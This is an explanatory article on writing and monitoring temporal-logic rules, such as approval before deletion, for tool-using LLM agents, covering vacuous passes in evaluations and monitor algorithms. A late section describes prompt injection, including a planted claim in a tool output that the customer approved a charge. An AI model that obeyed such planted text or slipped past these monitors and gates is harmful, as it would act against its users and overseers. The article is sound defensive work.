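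Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as looking for formulas that hold and would still hold if they were stricter. Kupferman and Vardi gave a general method in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). For each part of the formula, the method substitutes the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. A part under an even number of negations becomes "false", and a part under an odd number becomes "true". If the formula still holds, that part did not affect the result, and the pass is vacuous.

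The approval rule, Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*), has two atoms to test:

- Replacing *approve* with "false" gives Always (not *delete*), or Never *delete*. If this holds, the rule passed because there were no deletions.
- Replacing *delete* with "true" gives Always (Once *approve*), which means that an approval occurred at the first step. If this holds, the rule passed because the approval was there from the start, and the agent could have deleted files at any moment without breaking it.

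The second test finds a problem that counting deletions misses. Suppose every run in a 100-run test set opens with the owner's approval. The agent could then delete files in every run and always pass, even if it never checks for approval.

*Vacuity in Testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) extends the idea from proofs about all executions to finite sets of tests. A test set passes vacuously if every run in it also satisfies one of the stricter formulas. The paper calls vacuity strong if the system can't produce the relevant situation, as with an agent that has no tool for deleting files. Vacuity is weak if the system might produce the situation but the tests didn't, in which case more tests may help. Reading an LLM agent's list of tools and permissions can establish strong vacuity, but observing runs without deletions can't, because the next run may include one.

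For recorded trajectories, the method needs only one extra formula per atom, which the same program can evaluate on the same records. Ball and Kupferman also consider testing with runtime monitors, where a set of runs passes vacuously if it would also pass a monitor that permits fewer moves. For example, a set of runs without deletions would also pass a monitor that forbids all deletions.

A verdict on a whole test set is rather coarse for agents, however. One approved deletion in 100 runs makes Never *delete* false for the set, even though the other 99 runs did not test the rule. A definition for single runs is more useful. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a run vacuous if the rule's precondition never occurs in it. By this definition, the vacuous runs in agent A's record are exactly the 60 without a deletion.

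The substitution method also depends on how someone writes the formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* lists this kind of sensitivity among the weaknesses of syntactic definitions, along with the fact that they make the vacuity of too many formulas debatable. In the approval rule, for example, Once *approve* is equivalent to "*approve* or Previous Once *approve*". If a rule-writer uses the longer version and the method replaces its first *approve* with "false", the rule becomes "if *delete* then Previous Once *approve*". If each step has only one event, this holds in every run that satisfies the original rule, so the method reports a vacuous pass for all of them. The finding is correct but trivial, since it only means that nobody approved and deleted at the same step, so someone still has to judge which vacuous passes matter.

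### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to report how often the rule was triggered. In process mining, which checks records of business processes against rules, the standard term for the event that makes a rule apply is its activation. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) treats a rule without an activation as vacuously satisfied. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) classifies each trace as violating the rule, satisfying it or satisfying it vacuously. For agent A, the counts would be 4, 36 and 60, respectively.

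Process mining also has summary measures, but they need careful interpretation. The fulfilment ratio in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) is the share of activations that satisfy the rule. It is 0 if there are no activations, so agent D would get the same value as an agent that never had approval. The violation ratio distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for D and 100% for the other agent. *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019) calls the share of satisfied activations "support", and multiplies it by the share of traces with an activation to get "confidence". If each of A's 40 runs with a deletion contains exactly one, support is 90% and confidence is 36%. These measures count deletions, not runs, so a run with fifty deletions has fifty times the weight of a run with one, and a report should state which unit it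 uses.

Agent evaluations don't always separate these figures. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) excludes a run from the denominator of its unsafe rate if the safety judgement was unresolved and no violation was found, and it tracks evaluation coverage separately. But a run in which nothing risky came up still counts as safe, so the rate corresponds to agent A's 4%, not the 10%.

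A second remedy is to add tasks that force the trigger. For the shared drive, the task should be impossible to complete without deleting something, and the owner's behaviour should vary. In some runs approval is there from the start, in others the owner approves only when asked, and in others the owner refuses. The runs with a refusal need separate treatment because the correct behaviour is not to delete, which the formula counts as a vacuous pass. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before the run which tasks test the rule and counting all of them in the denominator, whatever the agent does. None of this works on benchmarks that record no approvals.

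Adding "and Once *delete*" to the safety rule would fail every agent that rightly deleted nothing, so that condition belongs in the design of the test set, even if changing the rule may look simpler. Bhardwaj and colleagues added a similar condition to their checks on finished work, which now also require that the work exists. They warn that an overly strict check will reject legitimate work.

The third remedy is to score task completion alongside safety, because an agent that does nothing violates no prohibition. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe an extreme case from their work on turning written policies into a gate that allows or blocks tool calls. An LLM translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked all tools until authentication, including the two that perform it. An agent behind this gate could never authenticate the user, so it could never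 break a rule or finish a task. Their compiler checks for such defects before the gate goes into use.

Their results also show why the denominator matters. On a benchmark of airline customer service, the finished gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the share fell from 86.9% (359 of 413) to 7.1% (2 of 28). But the total number of state-changing calls also fell, by two thirds with the first model and by 93% with the second, so one couldn't rule out from these figures alone that the gate had mostly stopped the agents from working. Yu and colleagues also measured task success, which improved significantly with Llama-3.3-70B, and with the first model when a task had to succeed in two, three or four trials in a row. In the retail part of the benchmark, the number of state-changing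 calls fell only from 611 to 582, while the share that violated the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

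## Writing approval-before-action rules

The English rule "no deletion without prior approval" leaves several questions open. It doesn't specify whether the owner can withdraw an approval, whether one approval covers several deletions, which files it covers, how long it lasts, or whether it still counts after someone has changed the file. Each answer leads to a different formula, but all of them share one outer form:

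Always (if *delete* then *condition*)

A rule-writer can find what a condition lacks by looking for a run that satisfies it but that the owner would still object to. The rule-writer can then strengthen the condition to exclude that run.

### Any earlier approval

The simplest condition is that an approval has occurred:

Always (if *delete* then Once *approve*)

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use this form for five classes of risky action, which are deletions and other irreversible actions, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out and changing device settings. Their rule for the first class is: Always, for every a, if *destructive*(a) then Once *approved*(a). They checked the rules on recorded agent runs from published benchmarks. In one run, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool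 named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes something. The monitor counts the confirm_for_deletion call as an approval because of its name, so the run passes.

The atom *approve* should be true only when the owner grants permission, which can't be determined from a tool's name alone. If it becomes true when the agent merely asks for permission, the rule accepts a run in which the owner answers "no" and the agent deletes the file anyway. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the result of the earlier call in a similar rule for a customer service agent. The agent may look up an order only after a call to a tool that finds the customer by email address has returned something other than "user not found".

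The approval rule is an instance of the precedence pattern, which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, included in a catalogue of recurring temporal rules. The catalogue was meant to spare engineers the work of composing formulas from scratch. In the precedence pattern, one event enables another. For example, a program may grant a lock only after a request for it. With *approve* and *delete* filled in, the future-time formula for the pattern is:

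if Eventually *delete* then ((not *delete*) Until (*approve* and not *delete*))

In words, if the agent ever deletes anything, an approval comes at some step before the first deletion. The equivalent past-time rule is Always (if *delete* then Previous Once *approve*). It needs Previous because, as Dwyer and colleagues point out, their formula requires the enabling event, here the approval, to come strictly first. Without Previous, the rule would also accept an approval at the same step as the deletion, which is a mistake if the log groups several events into one step.

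Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 511 (92%) matched one of the eight patterns in their catalogue. Only 26 were precedence rules, while 245 were response rules, in which one event has to follow another. These numbers are a poor guide to what AI agents need, because the specifications came from fields such as communication protocols, avionics and databases, and Dwyer and colleagues had written 304 of them with their collaborators and students.

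### An approval that the owner can revoke

The running example satisfies the rule with Once *approve*, even though the owner revoked the approval at step 4 and the agent deleted a second file at step 5. The repair is the rule from the earlier sections in which a revocation ends the approval:

Always (if *delete* then ((not *revoke*) Since *approve*))

The running example violates this rule at step 5. Expressing the rule with the catalogue takes two patterns. The precedence pattern covers the time up to the first approval, and the absence pattern forbids deletions from each revocation until the next approval.

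The left side of Since excludes every event that ends an approval. If an approval should also lapse at the end of a session, "not *revoke*" becomes "not (*revoke* or *session_end*)".

### One approval for one deletion

The run *approve*, *delete*, *delete* satisfies the revocation rule, because nobody revoked anything. This is wrong if the owner meant to allow a single deletion. Dwyer and colleagues note the same gap in the precedence pattern, which doesn't guarantee a one-to-one correspondence between the two kinds of event. To close it, the deletion itself has to end the approval:

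Always (if *delete* then Previous ((not *delete*) Since *approve*))

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | *approve* | *delete* | *delete* | *approve* | *delete* |
| (not *delete*) Since *approve* | T | F | F | T | F |
| Previous ((not *delete*) Since *approve*) | F | T | F | F | T |
| if *delete* then Previous (…) | T | T | F | T | T |

The formula checks whether an unused approval existed just before the deletion. Without Previous, the condition would fail at every deletion in the table, including the approved ones, because "not *delete*" is false at the step where the agent deletes. If revocations should still cancel approvals, the left side of Since becomes "not *delete* and not *revoke*".

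Approvals don't accumulate under this rule. In the run *approve*, *approve*, *delete*, *delete*, the second deletion is a violation because the first ended both approvals. An owner who approved two files one after the other would find this too strict. The two approvals can be distinguished in the formula only if the atoms include the file name.

The rule-writer must also decide whether a failed attempt uses up an approval. In *LEANGUARD*, an operation whose outcome remains unknown still counts as used, and the system doesn't retry it automatically. At worst, this causes an unnecessary request for confirmation, whereas a retry could carry out the same action twice.

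### Approval of this particular file

Suppose the owner approves the deletion of file a, and the agent deletes file b. All the rules so far accept this run, because their atoms don't mention files. The repair is to give the atoms an argument:

Always, for every file x: if *delete*(x) then Previous ((not *delete*(x) and not *revoke*(x)) Since *approve*(x))

Here *delete*(x) means the agent deletes file x at the current step. If the files are known in advance, "for every file x" is shorthand for one copy of the rule per file. First-order temporal logic allows variables like x even when the files are not known in advance.

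The formula has to use the same x throughout. "If the agent deletes some file, then Once the owner approved some file" has two separate variables, so it accepts a run in which the owner approves file a and the agent deletes file b. Omitting x on the left side of Since makes the rule too strict, because revoking the approval for file a would then end the approval for every other file.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) describes both errors in a system that guides agents through written procedures. In its example, an agent must check the distance between two cities before it books a trip, and it may not book a flight if the distance is below 500 km. If the formulas left out the route, a check of Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short distance would prohibit flights on every route.

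Sometimes the two events don't share an argument. In the customer service rule of Kamath and colleagues, the agent identifies a customer by email address and then looks up an order by its number. The rule connects the two events through a database record, requiring that the identified customer own the order. Without this link, customers could identify themselves correctly and then ask for someone else's order.

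Rule-writers faced the same choices long before LLM agents. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, formalised a rule about medical privacy. A hospital or doctor may send a patient's health information to someone else only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented beforehand. The consent part of their formula has the form:

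Once *consents*(patient, *send*(sender, recipient, patient, type of information))

One consent from the patient covers any number of later messages from the same sender to the same recipient, provided they contain the same type of information, because the formula doesn't tie consent to a particular message. Adding the message as an argument to the consent would require a new consent for each message.

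Naming the object also means that the single-use condition rarely matters for deletions, because an agent can delete a given file only once unless someone restores it. The condition matters much more for actions that can be repeated on the same object, such as refunds to one bank account.

### An approval no older than 24 hours

The owner approves the deletion of a file on Monday, and the agent deletes it on Thursday. None of the formulas so far can exclude this run, because they refer only to the order of steps. The repair is a time window on Once:

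Always, for every file x: if *delete*(x) then Once≤24h *approve*(x)

Once≤24h φ is true at step t if φ was true at some step j ≤ t that occurred at most 24 hours before t. Checking this requires a clock time for every step. The water-tank example in the section on exact meanings could use nested Previous operators because all its steps represent the same length of time. An agent's steps can be milliseconds or days apart, so counting them doesn't measure time.

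Kekatos and colleagues apply such a window to an agent that exports data with a person's consent. An export 12 hours after consent satisfies the rule, but one 48 hours after consent violates it. If the person renews consent 10 hours before the later export, that export is acceptable. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the logs for these cases themselves.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) illustrates what a logic without time windows misses. On eighteen records of medical evacuation missions, a monitor with time windows reported violations at six points. DejaVu, a monitor for past-time rules, checked a version of the rules without the time limits and flagged five of the six. At the remaining point, all the required clearances were present and only the elapsed time was wrong, so DejaVu's verdict was correct for the rules it had.

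In some logics, a formula can refer directly to the time of a step instead of attaching a window to an operator. Garg and colleagues do this for a rule that gives an organisation 30 days to answer a patient's request for their own records. Written this way, the approval rule is "if *delete*(x) at time τ, then Once (*approve*(x) at some time τ′, with τ′ ≥ τ − 24 hours)".

If a rule limits how old an approval can be, the monitor only needs to check the latest approval, because every other one is older. If a rule sets a minimum waiting period, such as "approved at least one hour ago", the latest approval may be too recent while an earlier one is old enough, so the monitor can't discard the earlier one.

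An approval can also expire without any event. The formula (not *revoke*) Since *approve* changes value only when an event occurs, but Once≤24h *approve* can become false while the agent is idle. A program that decides whether to allow a deletion therefore has to evaluate the formula at the time of the deletion, not at the time of the agent's last action.

When a rule combines the time window with the single-use condition, the window has to stay outside Previous. The formula Previous ((not *delete*(x)) Since≤24h *approve*(x)) puts it inside, which measures the approval's age at the step before the deletion. If the owner approves on Monday and the next step is the deletion on Thursday, that age is zero, so the formula accepts the deletion even though the approval is more than 24 hours old.

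### An approval of the current version

The owner looks at an old draft and approves its deletion. An hour later, a colleague adds a new chapter to it, and then the agent deletes the file. The approval is recent, unused and for the right file, but the owner never saw the new chapter. An edit should therefore also end the approval. Together with the earlier repairs, the rule becomes:

Always, for every file x: if *delete*(x) then

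- Previous ((not *delete*(x) and not *revoke*(x) and not *edit*(x)) Since *approve*(x)), and
- Once≤24h *approve*(x)

The two conditions could refer to different approvals. With one event per step, this makes no difference, because if any approval satisfies one of the conditions, the latest approval does too.

The atom *edit*(x) has to cover everyone's edits, not just the agent's. If the trajectory contains only the agent's tool calls, the colleague's change is missing and the rule allows the deletion. *LEANGUARD* compares states instead. When an action needs confirmation, the system ties the user's answer to the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the details shown to the user and a "revision", which is a digest of the data the permission depends on. If the data changes, the digest no longer matches, even if no event recorded the change.

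The two methods can disagree when someone edits a file and then undoes the edit. The formula with *edit*(x) requires a new approval, but a digest of the contents alone matches again, so the old approval still counts. That may be reasonable for deleting a file, since the contents are the ones the owner saw.

### Permanent prohibitions

Some events should rule out an action for the rest of the run. For example, nobody may modify the accounts after an auditor has closed the audit:

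Always (if *modify* then Never *audit_closed*)

In the run *modify*, *audit_closed*, *read*, *modify*, the first modification is acceptable and the second is a violation. After *audit_closed* has been true, Never *audit_closed* stays false, so no later event can lift the prohibition.

In English, this rule puts the trigger first, as in "once the audit is closed, never modify the accounts", so it is easy to mistranslate as Always (if *audit_closed* then Never *modify*). Because Never refers to the past, this formula forbids modifications before the audit closes and allows them afterwards. Future-time formulas also put the trigger first. Anand and colleagues write their flight rule as Globally (if *distance_small* then Globally not *booked_flight*), for each route. The past-time version puts the action first: Always (if *booked_flight* then Never *distance_small*).

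If the auditor can reopen the accounts, the prohibition is no longer permanent and the condition becomes (not *audit_closed*) Since *reopen*. This must be the weak form of Since, because the accounts are open from the start.

### Caps on repeated actions

A limit of two transfers means that a third must never occur:

Never (*transfer* and Previous Once (*transfer* and Previous Once *transfer*))

The part in the outer brackets is true at any transfer with at least two transfers before it. The formula adds one level of nesting to the earlier formula for "at most once", and each further increase of one in the limit adds another level.

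Replacing Once with Since makes the count start again after some event. The following formula allows at most two transfers between one approval and the next:

Never (*transfer* and Previous ((not *approve*) Since (*transfer* and Previous ((not *approve*) Since *transfer*))))

Dwyer and colleagues use a comparable rule to show how hard future-time formulas can be to write. Under this rule, an elevator called to a floor may arrive there at most twice before its doors open there. Expressing it in future-time logic takes five nested Until operators.

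Nesting works for small, fixed numbers. *SoK* points out that past-time logic with only true and false values can't do arithmetic, so a limit on a rate or a total amount of money needs a special encoding or a richer logic.

Rate limits are also hard to express with nested time windows. Kekatos and colleagues have a rule that forbids a third action on a device within six hours. A nested formula that gives each Once its own six-hour window doesn't express this rule. If the agent acts at hours 0, 5 and 10, the formula reports a violation because each action comes within six hours of the one before, even though no six-hour period contains more than two actions. The formula has to measure every time difference from the latest action, which is possible if it can refer to that action's time.

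### Confirmation after untrusted content

An agent that reads an email or a web page may find instructions there that an attacker has planted. One precaution is to require a fresh confirmation from the user before the agent sends anything after reading such content. Let *untrusted* be true when the agent reads content from an outside source:

Always (if *send* then (((not *untrusted*) Since *confirm*) or Never *untrusted*))

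This condition is the weak form of Since. Its second half lets the agent send messages without confirmation as long as it has read nothing from outside.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | *send* | *untrusted* | *send* | *confirm* | *send* | *untrusted* | *send* |
| Condition | T | F | F | T | T | F | F |

The messages at steps 1 and 5 are acceptable, while those at steps 3 and 7 are violations. With strong Since, the message at step 1 would also be a violation, and the user would have to confirm messages in runs where no attacker could have interfered.

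Unlike *edit*(x) in the deletion rule, *untrusted* does not take a message or recipient as an argument. A planted instruction can affect anything the agent does afterwards, so reading one untrusted page should cancel every earlier confirmation. The confirmation can still take the message it covers as an argument.

The confirmation must also come from a source that the attacker can't write to. In an example from *LEANGUARD*, an attacker plants a claim in the output of a shop's tool that the customer has already approved a charge to the attacker's gift card. The system ignores the claim because it accepts confirmations only from a separate trusted screen.

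### How people misread temporal formulas

Short temporal formulas are easy to get wrong, even for people who know the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied this for ordinary future-time LTL in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students in a university applied logic course wrote questions and answered each other's. The team then gave the most revealing questions to another 57 students from the same course, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

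In the later rounds, participants translated formulas into English, translated English sentences into formulas, and decided whether a given formula was true of a given sequence of states. The sentences were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Two of the researchers defined eleven categories of wrong answer over eight trial rounds, then sorted the answers into them. Their agreement on a final test of 28 formulas was very high (Cohen's kappa 0.91).

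| Participants | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was therefore about twice as error-prone as reading them, and it is the task that a rule-writer has to do.

Participants' most common error when writing formulas was leaving out the Globally operator. Of their 398 formulas, 64 had an error with Globally, and most of these omitted it. At least one answer to every question in every round had such an error. The equivalent mistake in past-time logic is leaving out the outer Always, which produces a rule that passes any run ending with a harmless event.

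Other errors concerned the step at which a condition applies. Some participants wrote "x and y" where they meant "x, and then y at the next step". In English, "and" can imply an order, as in "she knocked and went in", but the logical "and" doesn't. Similarly, the past-time rule "Once *approve* and Once *delete*" doesn't specify whether approval came before deletion.

Four of the researchers' answers treated Eventually as if it referred only to the first step at which something happens. For example, "The Red light is on in exactly one state" became a formula meaning "at some point Red is on, and it is off from then on". That formula is also true if the light comes on five times, because the fifth time is the last. The past-time formula Once (*delete* and not Previous Once *delete*) can be misread as "exactly once" in the same way. Every run with at least one deletion satisfies it, because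 one deletion is always the first.

Participants also confused the strong and weak forms of Until, treating "x Until y" as true even if y never happens. When they judged sequences of states, 29 answers from the 57 students, 2 from the researchers and 9 from the 11 students in the last round showed this error. Someone with the same misunderstanding of Since would expect (not *revoke*) Since *approve* to be true of a run with no approval.

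Some wrong answers came from misreading the English rather than misunderstanding the logic. "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some participants took it to mean that the light would switch from off to on. "The deletion is approved" is similarly ambiguous, since it can describe either the event of approving or the state that follows.

The study is limited as evidence about approval rules because Greenman and colleagues didn't test past-time operators, so the parallels with Once and Since are only plausible. All the students came from one course at one university, and the researchers each answered only nine questions. Participants also had no tool for checking what their formulas meant. Still, the errors appeared with two notations and two devices. Experienced authors make mistakes too. About 10 of the 555 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues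 collected were clearly wrong, either because they didn't match their own description or because they made no sense.

It helps to write down some short runs and their correct verdicts before writing the formula. For a rule with single-use, revocable approvals, *approve*, *delete* should pass, as should a run with no deletion and a run with a harmless step between the approval and the deletion. The runs *delete*, *approve*; *approve*, *revoke*, *delete*; and *approve*, *delete*, *delete* should all fail. A run with a violation in the middle and a harmless last step should also fail, but a formula missing its outer Always would pass it.

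Anand and colleagues automate this method, partly because they consider such translations difficult even for experts. One LLM translates a written manual into formulas, and another writes test runs from the same manual and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the labels with the formulas' results and returns any disagreement. The LLM that wrote the formulas can then revise them or contest the label. Anand and colleagues consider agreement at the end some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but not proof that they capture every requirement.

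## How a monitor computes the verdict

A monitor reads a trajectory step by step and reports at each step whether a formula holds. The definition of Since refers to the whole prefix, but a monitor doesn't have to store the prefix. The algorithm of Havelund and Roşu relies on the fact that the value of a past-time operator at step t depends only on what is true at t and on values from step t−1:

- once(t) = φ(t) or once(t−1), with once(0) = false
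- always(t) = φ(t) and always(t−1), with always(0) = true
- since(t) = ψ(t) or (φ(t) and since(t−1)), with since(0) = false

Here once(t) is the value of Once φ at step t, and the other operators are written the same way. Step 0 stands for the empty prefix, so each operator's starting value is its value on the empty prefix.

The third line covers two cases. If ψ is true now, the current step is the witness. Otherwise the witness must be an earlier step, so φ must be true now and φ Since ψ must have been true one step ago.

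For Previous φ, the monitor stores the value of φ for one step, starting with false. Never φ has the recurrence never(t) = (not φ(t)) and never(t−1), and starts with true. Weak Since has the same recurrence as strong Since but starts with true, so the starting value alone determines whether a permission exists by default. The 2002 paper uses the strong form on the right-hand side of its recurrence for weak Since, which must be a mistake. A monitor built that way would withdraw a default permission at step 2 even if nobody had revoked it.

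### The single-use rule by hand

The single-use approval rule is:

Always (if *delete* then Previous ((not *delete*) Since *approve*))

It has three temporal operators, but the bits for Previous and Since would be identical, because both store the latest value of the Since formula. Two bits are therefore enough. The bit *unused* records whether an unused approval exists, and the bit *ok* records whether the rule has held at every step so far. At each step, the monitor does the following:

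1. It evaluates the inner rule, which is true if *delete* is false or the stored *unused* is true.
2. It sets *ok* to "*ok* and the result of line 1".
3. It sets *unused* to "*approve* or (not *delete* and *unused*)".

On the shared-drive run, this gives:

| Step | Event | Inner rule | *unused* after the step | *ok* after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | F | T |
| 1 | *read* | T | F | T |
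| 2 | *approve* | T | T | T |
| 3 | *delete* | T | F | T |
| 4 | *revoke* | T | F | T |
| 5 | *delete* | **F** | F | **F** |

At step 3, the monitor reads *unused* = T from step 2, accepts the deletion and sets the bit to F. The first deletion used up the approval, so the bit is still F at step 5 and the second deletion violates the rule. The revocation at step 4 has no effect, because this formula doesn't contain *revoke*.

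The order of the three lines matters. If the monitor updated *unused* first, the bit would already be F when the monitor checked the deletion at step 3, and an approved deletion would count as a violation. Havelund and Roşu avoid such errors with two arrays, one for the previous step and one for the current step. The monitor fills the second array starting with the innermost subformulas, and copies it over the first only at the end.

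### Memory and time

Each of the two arrays holds one bit per subformula, so the example formula in the 2002 paper, which has nine subformulas, needs 18 bits. But the next step uses only three of the nine stored values, one for each temporal operator, because the monitor can recompute the rest from the current atoms. In *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu turned this observation into a general algorithm that stores one bit per temporal operator.

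He also showed that, in general, fewer bits are not enough. Suppose an agent has ten tools, each with its own single-use approval. Any combination of used and unused approvals can arise, and the next call may depend on any one of those approvals, so the monitor has to distinguish 2¹⁰ situations, which takes ten bits.

The monitor evaluates each part of the formula once per step, so the time per step grows with the length of the formula. It does not grow with the length of the trajectory, because the monitor never returns to earlier steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, the monitor reads 10,000 steps, whereas a program that reread the whole prefix at every step would read about 50 million.

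Other formalisms can require far more memory to monitor. Formulas of future-time LTL can require memory exponential in their length. Roşu proved that for regular expressions with a "not" operator, the memory can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the expression.

Evaluating the atoms can take more computation than evaluating the logic. Havelund and Roşu call atom evaluation the most computationally demanding part of their code and suggest skipping any evaluation that can't affect the result. In the single-use rule, if *unused* is true and the agent isn't deleting anything, the bit stays true whatever the value of *approve*, so the monitor can skip evaluating *approve*. This is worthwhile if a language model would have to read a chat message to decide whether it contains an approval.

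### Scoring a finished run and checking a call in advance

A monitor can use the same recurrences to score a stored trajectory or to check each tool call before it runs. Havelund and Roşu describe a similar pair of designs for Java programs. In one, the monitor runs as a separate process, possibly on another computer, and receives events from the program. In the other, the monitor is part of the program, so a violation can raise an exception and let the program recover or change course. They call the first design "offline" even though it checks events as they arrive, while other authors reserve the word for checking stored logs.

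To check a proposed deletion, the monitor provisionally adds it to the prefix as the next step and evaluates the inner rule with *delete* set to true. If the rule holds, the deletion runs and the monitor keeps the updated bits. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old bits. In the example, it would allow the deletion at step 3 and block the one at step 5.

A gate of this kind should test the inner rule without Always in front. Always (rule) stays false after a single violation, even one that happened before the gate was installed, so a gate that tested it would refuse every later call, including harmless reads.

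If the agent requests two deletions at once and the gate checks both against the same stored bits, one unused approval lets both through. The gate therefore has to process simultaneous calls one at a time and update the bits between them. It also has to detect whether an approval is revoked between the check and the deletion, or its verdict will be out of date.

A gate can refuse only the agent's actions. The owner could violate the rule Never *revoke* at any time, and refusing tool calls wouldn't prevent that. Rules for a gate should therefore have the form "if *action* then *condition*", where the gate controls the action.

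Scoring a run after it ends can't prevent harm, but it can apply a new rule to old records. It can also estimate which calls a gate would have refused, although only the first refusal in each run is certain. After that refusal, the agent would have received an error message and might have asked for approval, tried another tool or given up, but the record only shows what happened when the call was allowed.

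### Refused and failed calls

The formula does not define *delete*, so a refused or failed call may or may not count as a deletion. Suppose the owner approves one deletion, the agent's first attempt fails because the file is locked, and its second succeeds. If *delete* means "the agent calls the deletion tool", the second call violates the single-use rule. If it means "a file is deleted", the run passes, which is probably what the owner intended.

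A gate has to decide before the result is known, so it must at first treat an allowed call as a deletion. If the tool then reports that it deleted nothing, the monitor can restore the bits it had before the call, as long as no other event has happened in between. After a timeout, the file may or may not be gone, and *LEANGUARD* counts the approval as used.

If refused calls count as deletions, a gate that works perfectly still produces records full of violations. Refused calls can also use up approvals. A separate rule might refuse an approved deletion because a backup is running. If the trajectory records this as *delete*, the approval is used up even though the file was never deleted.

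The atom *request_delete* is true when the agent asks for a deletion, and *delete* is true when the deletion takes place. A rule about *delete* tests the agent and the gate together. A rule that tests the agent alone uses "if *request_delete*" as its outer condition but keeps *delete* on the left side of Since, so that only real deletions use up an approval. If the gate refuses twenty unapproved requests, the first rule holds and the second has twenty violations. An evaluator who looked only at the first rule would not learn how the agent might behave without the gate.

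### From bits to sets

When the atoms take a file name as an argument, one bit for the whole drive is no longer enough. The monitor needs the set of files with an unused approval. The recurrence for Since carries over, with set operations in place of "and", "or" and "not":

unused(t) = files approved at t, together with those files in unused(t−1) that the agent does not delete at t

In the run *approve*(a), *approve*(b), *delete*(a), *delete*(c), the stored set is {a} after step 1, {a, b} after step 2 and {b} after step 3. Deleting c at step 4 is a violation because c isn't in the set.

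This set grows with the number of files that the owner has approved and the agent hasn't yet deleted. For a rule with Once *approve*(x), the set never shrinks. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* (2018) explains more generally that formulas without data need a fixed amount of memory, but with data the number of stored values can grow without limit as the run goes on.

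Time windows reduce the memory a monitor needs, because entries older than the window cannot affect the verdict. For the condition Once≤24h *approve*(x), the monitor stores the time of the latest approval for each file and deletes the entry after 24 hours. Memory use then depends on how many files the owner approves in a day, not on the length of the run.

To check a minimum age, a monitor stores the earliest time instead of the latest. Hublet and colleagues use the example of an organisation that must notify users within 30 days of processing their data. The organisation violates this rule if it processed data more than 30 days ago and no notification has followed. The monitor stores two numbers: the latest clock time it has read, and the time of the earliest processing event with no notification after it.

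When a rule sets both a minimum and a maximum age, such as "approved between one hour and 24 hours ago", the monitor has to store several approval times for each file. The earliest approval may have expired and the latest may be too recent, while one in between is valid.

### MonPoly and DejaVu

Metric first-order temporal logic has both variables and time windows. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor for this logic that works on stored logs and live events.

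MonPoly evaluates the negation of a rule and returns the values that make it true. For the file rule, the negation is "the agent deletes x now, and x had no unused approval just before", so MonPoly returns the files that the agent wrongly deleted. This is more useful than only reporting that the rule was violated. For each part of the formula, MonPoly stores a finite table of the values that satisfy it. It updates these tables at every step, starting with the innermost parts.

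The tables must be finite, which restricts how a rule-writer can use "not". Infinitely many possible file names satisfy "x has no approval", so MonPoly rejects that condition when it is used alone. It accepts "the agent deletes x, and x has no approval", because only the files being deleted can satisfy it.

MonPoly can also add up amounts, which plain past-time logic can't. One of its example rules limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. In the sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports a total of $12,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total, but his withdrawals on days 20 and 60 are too far apart to violate the rule. MonPoly stores its tables as sets, so it would count two withdrawals of the same amount by the same person as one unless the formula includes the step number. Without it, Alice's total would be $6,000 and MonPoly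 would miss the violation.

MonPoly also allows some future-time conditions, provided they have a deadline, as in "a manager approves the report within six days of publication". It postpones its verdict until it has read the events up to the deadline. A gate couldn't use this rule to decide whether to allow the publication.

In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the prefix. In *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) proved a similar bound for the underlying algorithm, based on the amount of data in the prefix and subject to an additional restriction. Even so, researchers in a study with Google used MonPoly to check policies on more than 26 billion events from two years. They divided the logs into slices and ran a separate copy of MonPoly on each, which suits stored logs better than live checking.

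DejaVu, the past-time monitor that researchers also tried on the medical evacuation records, stores its sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions. Each file name gets a binary code, and the diagram uses the bits to determine whether the name is in the set. According to the paper *DejaVu*, the monitor construction for formulas without data extends naturally to these diagrams. Taking the complement of a set is also very efficient, so "x has no approval" is easier to handle than with finite tables.

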